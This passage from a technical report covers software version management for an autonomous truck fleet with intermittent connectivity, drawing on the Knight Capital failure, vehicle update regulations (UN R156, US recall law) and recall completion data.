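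When vehicles exchange radio messages to agree on a common level of cooperation, a lost message can leave them at different levels, a problem that *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures* (2014) addresses. Trucks in a platoon should therefore open their gaps before they change format, and close them only after every truck has confirmed the change.

The operator should add a new format before removing the old one. For messages between vehicles in the example fleet, this takes four months:

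1. On day 0, the operator publishes a release that reads both formats but still sends the old one. The last monthly vehicle receives it on day 30 and reports on day 60.
2. On day 60, the operator publishes a release that sends the new format. The last report arrives on day 120.
3. On day 120, the operator can publish a release that no longer reads the old format.

If vehicles activated each release and reported the result before they left coverage, the change would take two months.

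Sometimes engineers cannot change the old receivers. The designers of TLS 1.3, a protocol that encrypts web traffic, found that older network equipment blocked its unfamiliar messages, so they wrapped the new messages to look like those of the previous version. Amador and colleagues suggest doing the same for vehicle warnings. Wrapping helps when an old vehicle only has to pass a message on, but the vehicle still can't understand new content.

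Engineers should never give an old field or command number a new meaning, because reusing it can trigger old software that nobody remembers, and leaving it unused has almost no downside.

### Knight Capital and the reused flag

The best-documented harm from mixed versions is Knight Capital's loss in August 2012. One of its eight servers had missed an update, and a reused flag triggered an old function on that server. The SEC's order explains how a single server caused the loss.

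The old function, Power Peg, split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when it had traded the right number of shares. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg. When the flag triggered the function in 2012, the count no longer worked, so the function kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

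Knight had installed the new code in stages, a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. But the stock exchange programme that used the flag did not begin until 1 August, so the earlier stages probably never ran the part that failed. Updating a first wave of vehicles may also fail to reveal a fault if the function that changed is not yet in use.

Knight also had no automatic way to stop trading. One part of its system detected that the customer orders were complete but did not pass this on to the program sending the trades. No check compared the orders leaving that program with those entering it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares but had not connected it to anything that could halt trading.

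A vehicle fleet can have the same weaknesses. A truck that reconnects after months offline may contain functions that engineers have forgotten, and a message from a newer server may trigger them. Engineers should delete old functions, or keep testing them for as long as a message can reach them. An independent check on the output would also help, for example by stopping a truck from entering an occupied stretch of road, whatever command it receives.

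The comparison has limits. Each of Knight's servers handled its own orders without having to coordinate with the other seven, so the case is good evidence about servers and vehicles but weak evidence about platoons or junctions. Knight could also have limited its losses by disconnecting the system from the market, which would have put nobody in physical danger. A moving vehicle needs a safe place to stop, and its operator may be unable to contact it. A truck makes far fewer decisions than the faulty server, which repeated its mistake millions of times in 45 minutes, but one wrong decision by a truck can kill someone.

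### How many combinations need testing

Four live versions make ten pairings, four between vehicles on the same version and six between vehicles on different ones. In general, *n* versions make *n*(*n* + 1)/2 pairings. The number of live versions depends on how often the operator publishes a release and how long vehicles stay disconnected. The table assumes that no vehicle is disconnected for more than 30 days.

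| Time between releases | Live versions | Pairings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5 or 6 | 15 or 21 |
| 10 days | 4 | 10 |
| 30 days | 2 | 3 |

Engineers do not have to repeat every test for each release. With four live versions, only four of the ten possible pairings include the newest one, and engineers have already tested the other six. If one vehicle leads and the other follows, the four versions make 16 combinations instead of ten. A platoon of three trucks can have 20 mixes of versions, even if the trucks' order does not matter.

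Fleet-wide averages can be a poor guide to which version pairings to test, because a pairing that is rare across the fleet can be much more common at one site. In the fleet above, one random encounter in 3,600 is between two vehicles that are both three releases behind. At a mine where every truck connects once a month, the figure is one in 36.

Publishing less often would reduce the number of pairings, but Bhattacharjee and Shi argue against it because large, infrequent releases delay safety fixes and make it harder to find which change caused a new fault. An operator could compromise by publishing every ten days for most vehicles and giving the trucks at remote mines only every third release. Those trucks would then have at most two versions among them, which make three pairings. Urgent fixes would still go to all vehicles and temporarily add another version.

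### Whether variety protects the fleet

Mixed versions also have a possible benefit. If every vehicle runs the same release, one fault can stop them all.

In a recent aviation case, an Airbus A320 briefly pitched down without a command, and investigators identified a flight-control computer as a possible cause. The European Union's aviation safety agency barred version L104 of this computer and required version L103+ instead (EASA, 2026). The order affected around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation. Aircraft that had never had L104 kept flying. On newer aircraft, the fix was essentially to reverse a recent software update, which took a few hours at most.

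Running several releases makes it less likely that the whole fleet stops at once, but it does not reduce the average number of vehicles affected. Suppose each release has a 2% chance of containing a fault that stops every vehicle running it. If all 1,000 vehicles run the same release, there is a 2% chance that all of them stop. If two unrelated releases each run on 500 vehicles, there is about a 4% chance that 500 stop and a 0.04% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of stopped vehicles is 20 in both cases.

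Splitting the fleet across software versions is worthwhile if 1,000 stopped vehicles do more than twice as much harm as 500, for example because they block enough streets to delay ambulances. If the fault causes separate collisions, the harm grows in proportion to the distance driven, and splitting the fleet does not reduce the average harm.

The calculation also assumes that the two releases have unrelated faults. Successive versions of one program share most of their code, and even different generations can share a fault. According to NHTSA, the fault that let a Waymo vehicle drive into flood water affected both the fifth and sixth generations of the company's driving system. If 80% of the faults that can stop vehicles fleet-wide are present in both releases, splitting the fleet between them reduces the chance of a complete stop only from 2% to about 1.6%. Splitting the fleet does not help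 if the fault is in a server that every vehicle depends on.

Older releases also have known faults. If the operator kept 140 vehicles on a release that causes one dangerous event per million km, those vehicles would have about ten such events a year, which is a lot to accept for protection against a fault that may never appear.

Version differences caused by poor network coverage are even less useful, because the vehicles left on old releases cannot take over from the ones that fail. A haul truck in a mine, for example, cannot replace a robotaxi that has stopped in a city. The operator gets better protection by updating in waves and keeping a proven release in each vehicle's second storage slot.

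### The minimum version

The operator needs to set a minimum version, which is the oldest release a vehicle can run and still be allowed to operate normally in the fleet. The operator should raise this minimum when an older release turns out to be dangerous, or when the server or other vehicles can no longer work safely with that release. An expiring driving permission can then restrict vehicles that the operator cannot contact.

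A single version number is not enough for this rule. A minimum version of L104 would have kept the suspect A320 computers in service and excluded the serviceable ones. The operator should instead send vehicles a signed list of permitted releases, which can exclude a recent release as well as old ones.

A strict minimum version reduces testing but takes vehicles out of normal service. If the operator of the example fleet publishes every ten days and permits only the newest three releases, the number of pairings to test falls from ten to six. Each vehicle that connects monthly then spends an average of five days out of every 30 below the minimum. If losing those days of normal service costs more than testing the four extra pairings, the operator should keep permitting the fourth release, provided it has no dangerous fault.

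Starlink enforced a minimum software version on its customers' satellite terminals in 2025. In October it notified owners whose software was badly out of date and set a deadline of 17 November. Starlink said that owners of terminals with version 2024.05.0 or later could still bring them back online after that date by loading the update by hand. Terminals with older software had to download the update from the satellites before the deadline or become permanently inoperable. Starlink later confirmed that those that missed the deadline no longer work. Owners could exchange outdated terminals until 1 May 2026, according to Starlink (2025).

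A few weeks' notice is short for equipment that may be in storage for a season. A fleet operator can avoid stranding vehicles by setting separate minimum software versions for driving and for receiving updates. The operator can raise the driving minimum within days, but should keep the update minimum low enough that any vehicle that may still return can be updated. The operator therefore has to maintain the old update protocol and the tools for portable drives long after vehicles stop driving on the old releases.

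### Readmitting a vehicle after months away

Suppose a truck returns after seven months in storage. It still has release 4, but the fleet has reached release 25. Staff and the server can bring it back into service in eight steps.

1. **Hold the truck.** It stays parked with autonomous driving disabled. If the workshop is elsewhere, staff tow it or supervise a slow trip without passengers or cargo. EASA's A320 rules contain a similar exception, which allows up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair site.
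2. **Identify its versions.** The truck sends its version manifest, and staff compare the computers with the maintenance records. Falco and Siegel (2020), in *A Distributed 'Black Box' Audit Trail Design Specification*, warn that some workshop tools change a computer's software without changing its recorded version. The truck should therefore compute a hash of the software on each computer instead of relying on the recorded version number.
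3. **Update it.** The truck first needs the current signing keys, because its own may have expired. It can install release 25 directly if release 4 supports the new package format and storage layout. If it doesn't, the truck first installs an intermediate release, say release 12, which can prepare the storage for release 25. It never drives on the intermediate release. Uptane's guidance has the server record anything unusual in the manifest, so that staff can intervene if no safe path exists.
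4. **Convert stored data.** The truck uploads its old logs, then converts copies of its calibrations and settings to the new format. It deletes unfinished trips and old commands, which might otherwise send it to a loading point that no longer exists.
5. **Refresh the maps.** Haul roads can move within weeks. The truck also needs every restriction currently in force, including those that the operator issued while it was away.
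6. **Check the sensors.** Staff clean the cameras and lidar, and test them against targets at known positions. A software check cannot tell whether somebody knocked a camera out of line during storage.
7. **Drive under limits.** The truck drives at low speed on a quiet route, without passengers, while staff watch its position, braking and messages to other vehicles.
8. **Release it.** If all the checks succeed, the server issues a normal driving permission. If one fails, the truck goes back to the first step.

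The fourth and fifth steps matter because old data can look valid. In October 2011, less than a year before its large loss, Knight used test data in a weekend exercise. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight could not check whether its systems were using stale data. A truck can check for stale data before it drives by comparing the date of each map and restriction file with the list on the server.

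A short drive under limits can reveal a badly aligned sensor or a failed data conversion, which would probably show within a few kilometres. It cannot show that the release itself is safe, because 200 km without a dangerous event rules out only faults that cause more than about one event per 67 km. For evidence about rarer faults, the operator has to rely on the vehicles that have already driven on release 25.

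Most vehicles running release 25 did not update directly from release 4 but installed every release in between, so they are not evidence that the direct update works. If 50 trucks still on release 4 return from winter storage in the same week, the operator should therefore readmit them to service in waves, starting with about five.

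## Recording and proving which vehicles have been updated

An operator uses its version records to decide when to lift a restriction, drop an old message format or close a recall. A disconnected vehicle sends no reports, so its record may be weeks out of date.

### What "updated" can mean

Suppose the operator of the example fleet publishes a release and has to report progress ten days later. Each vehicle downloads the release at its first contact, activates it that night and reports the result at its next contact, and 1% of vehicles fail at each of the download, installation and activation steps. The number of "updated" vehicles then depends on what the operator counts.

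| Meaning of "updated" | What may still be wrong | Vehicles on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Offered: the server has sent notice of the release | The vehicle may not have fetched the files | 933 |
| Downloaded: the vehicle has all the files | The files may sit unused for weeks | 924 |
| Installed: every computer has stored its new image | The vehicle still runs the old software | 914 |
| Activated: the vehicle runs the new release | The server may have no report of it | 905 |
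| Confirmed: the server has a signed version manifest showing the release | The software may have changed since the vehicle signed | 763 |

The operator could call the same fleet 93% or 76% updated, depending on which count it uses. The server can count offers and downloads as they happen, but on day 10 it cannot determine that 905 vehicles are running the release, because 142 of them have not yet confirmed it. Those 142 are mostly vehicles that connect weekly and have not yet made their second contact.

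Only the last figure is proof that vehicles have been updated, and it must be dated because a vehicle's manifest can become inaccurate after it is sent. This happens, for example, if a workshop fits a spare brake computer the next day.

### Reporting an incomplete result

Seventy days after the release, 970 vehicles have confirmed it. Technicians have updated another 20 from portable drives without a report, and 10 are unaccounted for. An honest statement of this result would be:

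> By day 70, 970 of 1,000 vehicles had sent signed manifests showing release 11 on every computer. Technicians recorded installing it on 20 more, but we have no manifests from those vehicles. The other 10 have not made contact for at least 35 days, and we do not know which release they are running.

The true share is therefore between 97% and 100%. Reporting 99% would give a technician's note the same weight as a signed manifest. If 1% of vehicles again fail at each of the three steps, about 3% fail overall, and the chance that all 20 succeeded is only 55%.

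The operator could also reach 100% by leaving the ten silent vehicles out of the total. US recall statistics allow some deductions of this kind. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) defines the completion rate as the number of remedied vehicles divided by the number recalled, excluding from the latter any vehicles the manufacturer reports as exported, stolen, scrapped or unavailable for another legitimate reason. Silence alone is not such a reason, so the operator needs evidence, such as a scrapyard's receipt, before it removes a truck from the count. NHTSA acknowledges that it cannot verify either the repairs or the deductions manufacturers report.

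For safety decisions, the operator should treat all 30 unconfirmed vehicles as if they still ran the old release. For example, the server should keep supporting the old message format. The operator should send technicians first to the 10 unknown vehicles, because the other 20 probably have the fix.

### Offline updates leave no report

The 20 vehicles lack manifests because of a gap in PURE-2, Uptane's extension for offline updates. An online update ends with a new signed manifest, but in Oster and Wise's offline procedure the computers create no version reports. A factory can therefore use the procedure on computers that do not yet have signing keys. In a working fleet, however, the server lists the old release until the vehicle reconnects.

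Until the server records that a truck has the fix, the operator may send a second technician to it or keep it under a restriction it no longer needs. The opposite error is more dangerous. If a technician at a mine replaces a truck's computer with a spare that carries old software, the server still lists the truck as repaired.

Oster and Wise warn that operators must account for possible unrecorded changes of any kind. They note that many on-board computers still accept new software from anyone who can reach a particular jumper, a small connector on the circuit board. A manufacturer that adopts PURE-2 can remove such access points, because technicians no longer need them. All changes then go through one program, which can keep a full update history on the vehicle.

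### Signed receipts and on-board logs

PURE-2 does not define a receipt, but an operator could add one if the vehicle's computers have signing keys.

1. Before the trip, the server writes a new random number to the portable drive.
2. After the truck has activated the release and passed its tests, each computer signs a report of the version it is running and a hash of that software.
3. The gateway combines these reports with the vehicle's identity, the time, the name of the bundle and the random number. It signs the result, writes it to the drive and keeps a copy.
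4. The technician brings the drive back, and the server checks the signatures and the number before it changes its record.
5. The truck sends its own copy at the next contact, in case the technician has lost the drive.

The random number prevents anyone from passing off a receipt from an earlier visit as a new one. The technician has to wait until the update is activated, because a receipt written before then would prove only that the files are in storage. Even a correct receipt shows only what the truck was running when the receipt was written, and the truck may return to its old release during the trial period that follows.

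Such a receipt for eight computers takes up about a kilobyte with today's short signatures. A truck with a slow satellite transmitter could send it in about nine seconds at 1,000 bits a second, so the operator would not have to wait for the technician to return. With post-quantum signatures, the receipt would grow to about 22 kilobytes and take three minutes to send.

A log on the vehicle can show what happened between receipts. It should record every attempted installation, failed check, power cut and return to an older version. The gateway can include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that altering or deleting an old entry breaks the chain. Removing the most recent entries leaves the rest of the chain intact, so the server should store the latest hash at every contact and check that the next log it receives still contains it. The log cannot show whether the gateway wrote false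 entries from the start, so each computer should sign its own version report.

### UN Regulation 156

The main international rule on vehicle software updates is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156*, in force since 22 January 2021. It covers cars, goods vehicles, trailers and agricultural vehicles in countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its software update management system (its procedures for preparing and recording updates). It also needs a separate approval for each type of vehicle.

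The text from the UN (2021) uses the word "execution" for installing and activating a downloaded update, so a vehicle that has only stored the new release has not completed the process. The requirements that matter most for a disconnected fleet are these:

- **Failed updates.** The vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state after a failed or interrupted over-the-air update.
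- **Power.** An over-the-air update may start only if the vehicle has enough power to finish it and, if necessary, to recover from a failure.
- **Skilled work.** If an over-the-air update requires something like a sensor recalibration, it may go ahead only when a qualified person is present or in control.
- **Records.** The manufacturer must keep a list of the vehicles that an update is meant for, and confirm that the update is compatible with their last known configuration.
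- **Result.** The manufacturer must show how the vehicle's user can learn whether an over-the-air update succeeded.

None of these provisions sets a deadline for updating a vehicle that is out of contact, or requires that vehicle to stop. Because the requirement refers to the "last known configuration", the manufacturer's information may be old. A manufacturer could therefore list all 1,000 vehicles as targets, check their last known versions and meet this requirement without establishing which 970 have the fix. The duty to make the result available to the user also helps little when the vehicle has no driver and the fleet manager is in another city.

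The regulation also defines a software identification number, the RXSWIN, for the software that affects a vehicle's approval under a particular UN regulation. Braking and steering software, for example, can have separate numbers. An inspector can read the numbers through the vehicle's diagnostic port without a network connection. If the vehicle doesn't store these numbers, the inspector must be able to read the software versions through the port instead.

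An RXSWIN may not show whether a vehicle has a particular fix, because the manufacturer has to change it only if the new software leads to an extended or new approval. If release 11 corrects a fault in the planner but does not affect any approval, the RXSWIN can stay the same. A technician checking whether a truck has the fix should therefore read the version manifest.

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum has adopted, by 42 votes to none, a first series of amendments on how manufacturers implement the RXSWIN, according to *UN R156* (2025) by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules. A later paper for the responsible UN task force, also summarised in *UN R156*, interprets the amendments to mean that updates to vehicles already on the road require an RXSWIN for every approval that the manufacturer assesses during the update, except for systems it does not plan to update.

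A further proposal in May 2026 would have added provisions on software identification and updates to 13 UN regulations, including those on braking, steering and automated lane keeping. In April, the task force had also reviewed the software requirements in draft rules for automated driving systems, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

### ISO 24089 and China's standard

Regulation 156 states what a manufacturer must achieve but gives little detail on how. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's web page *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (last revised in May 2026) identifies ISO 24089 as the closest engineering standard. An April 2026 UN proposal for new guidance on the regulation also refers to the 2023 edition of ISO 24089. That guidance is not mandatory, and neither is the standard unless a law or contract requires it. An operator that needs a firm deadline for vehicles out of contact should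 therefore write one into its contract with the manufacturer.

China's mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. Like Regulation 156, it covers the manufacturer's update procedures and the vehicle's behaviour during an update.

### US recall law

In the United States, manufacturers must start a recall for any repair, including a software update, that removes an unreasonable safety risk, an NHTSA spokesperson told Teslarati. The agency added that owners need to know about an over-the-air remedy in case the download has problems or the fix proves inadequate.

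| Duty of the manufacturer | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify NHTSA of a safety defect | 5 working days |
| Notify owners by first-class mail | 60 days after the report to NHTSA |
| Send a second notice, if the remedy was not ready for the first | A reasonable time after it becomes available |
| Report the number of remedied vehicles | Every quarter for eight quarters, then yearly for three years |

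*Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, gives the five-day limit, and NHTSA's 2025 report gives the other deadlines. Manufacturers must provide the remedy for free. They must also file completion reports, even if they finished the work before the recall began. Waymo had finished its chain-and-gate fix before its recall began, but NHTSA's letter still asked the company for eight quarterly reports.

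The law sets no deadline for every vehicle to have the remedy. GAO notes that individual owners do not have to accept a repair, although companies may not rent out vehicles with open recalls or sell them as new. According to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), the agency can order further notices but cannot force consumers to fix their vehicles.

NHTSA's quarterly statistics count a vehicle as "unreachable" when the post could not deliver the letter to its owner. A car that connects to its server every night may therefore be counted as unreachable because its owner has moved. If the letter arrives, the car counts as reachable even if it has not contacted its server for a year. NHTSA has proposed that manufacturers also notify owners electronically, which would help with outdated addresses but not with vehicles that cannot download the fix.

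Large mining trucks built only for off-road work generally fall outside both Regulation 156 and US recall law, so their operators have to set their own update deadlines and rules for vehicles that miss them.

### Completion rates over the air and in workshops

The usual US baseline for recall completion comes from NHTSA's 2025 analysis of 3,297 light-vehicle recalls between 2010 and 2022. The major manufacturers had remedied 61% of their recalled vehicles by the fifth quarterly report. NHTSA's 2026 report gives a weighted average of 65.8% for vehicle recalls from 2012 to 2022. Neither figure separates over-the-air fixes from workshop repairs. The engineering consultancy Exponent noted in *Can Over-the-Air Updates Help Improve Vehicle Recall Compliance?* (August 2024) that NHTSA had published no completion statistics for over-the-air recalls.

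The table compares three individual Tesla recalls to give some idea of the difference. The data are from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) and *Recall Quarterly Report 24V276* (2025).

| Recall | Vehicles | First report | Fifth report | Latest report | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot controls (software) | 2,031,220 | 89.7% | 98.4% | 98.8%, January 2026 | 23,728 |
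| Detection of an unlatched hood (software) | 1,849,638 | 89.9% | 98.9% | 99.3%, July 2026 | 13,006 |
| Trapped accelerator pedal (presumably a workshop repair) | 3,878 | 50.3% | 91.8% | 91.8%, July 2025 | 318 |

The two software recalls had completion rates about 37 percentage points above the national 61%, but after five reports their advantage over Tesla's own pedal recall was only about seven points. The smaller figure is probably closer to the effect of wireless delivery, because it comes from comparing recalls by the same company. Vehicle age explains much of the remaining difference from the national rate. NHTSA calls age the main factor in low completion rates, and it reports an average of 84.1% between 2018 and 2022 for recalls in which the oldest vehicle was no more than three years old.

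The seven-point difference still has a large effect on the number of vehicles without a fix. At the fifth report, 8.2% of the vehicles in the pedal recall still had no fix, five to eight times the share in the software recalls. The software recalls were also far ahead at the first report, but this is weaker evidence of speed because the reports give the date when Tesla began to notify owners, not the date when the fix became available.

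The last few vehicles are slow to get the fix even over the air. In the latest quarter, Tesla fixed 7% of the cars still outstanding in the Autopilot recall and 11% of those in the hood recall. At these rates, halving the number of outstanding cars would take more than two years for the Autopilot recall and about a year and a half for the hood recall. Exponent notes that cars may miss an update because they are out of wireless range or because their owners decline it. The quarterly reports do not show how many cars missed the update for each reason.

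Some of the cars with open recalls may no longer exist. Tesla reported no vehicles as scrapped, stolen or exported in either software recall, which is hard to believe for about two million cars over two years. The three recalls are also a small sample from one manufacturer, and all involve cars with human drivers, so they are poor evidence about trucks that spend a month at a time outside coverage.

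A high completion rate does not show that the remedy works. In May 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for data on whether the Autopilot update kept drivers attentive, according to Drive Tesla's *NHTSA requests detailed data from Tesla on effectiveness of Autopilot OTA recall* (2024). AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls* reports that Volvo had completed 92.56% of a recall of 413,151 vehicles for faulty camera software when it had to replace the remedy, which reset the rate to zero. Operators should therefore record the exact release on each vehicle, because nobody can tell from an entry of "repaired" whether a vehicle needs the second fix.
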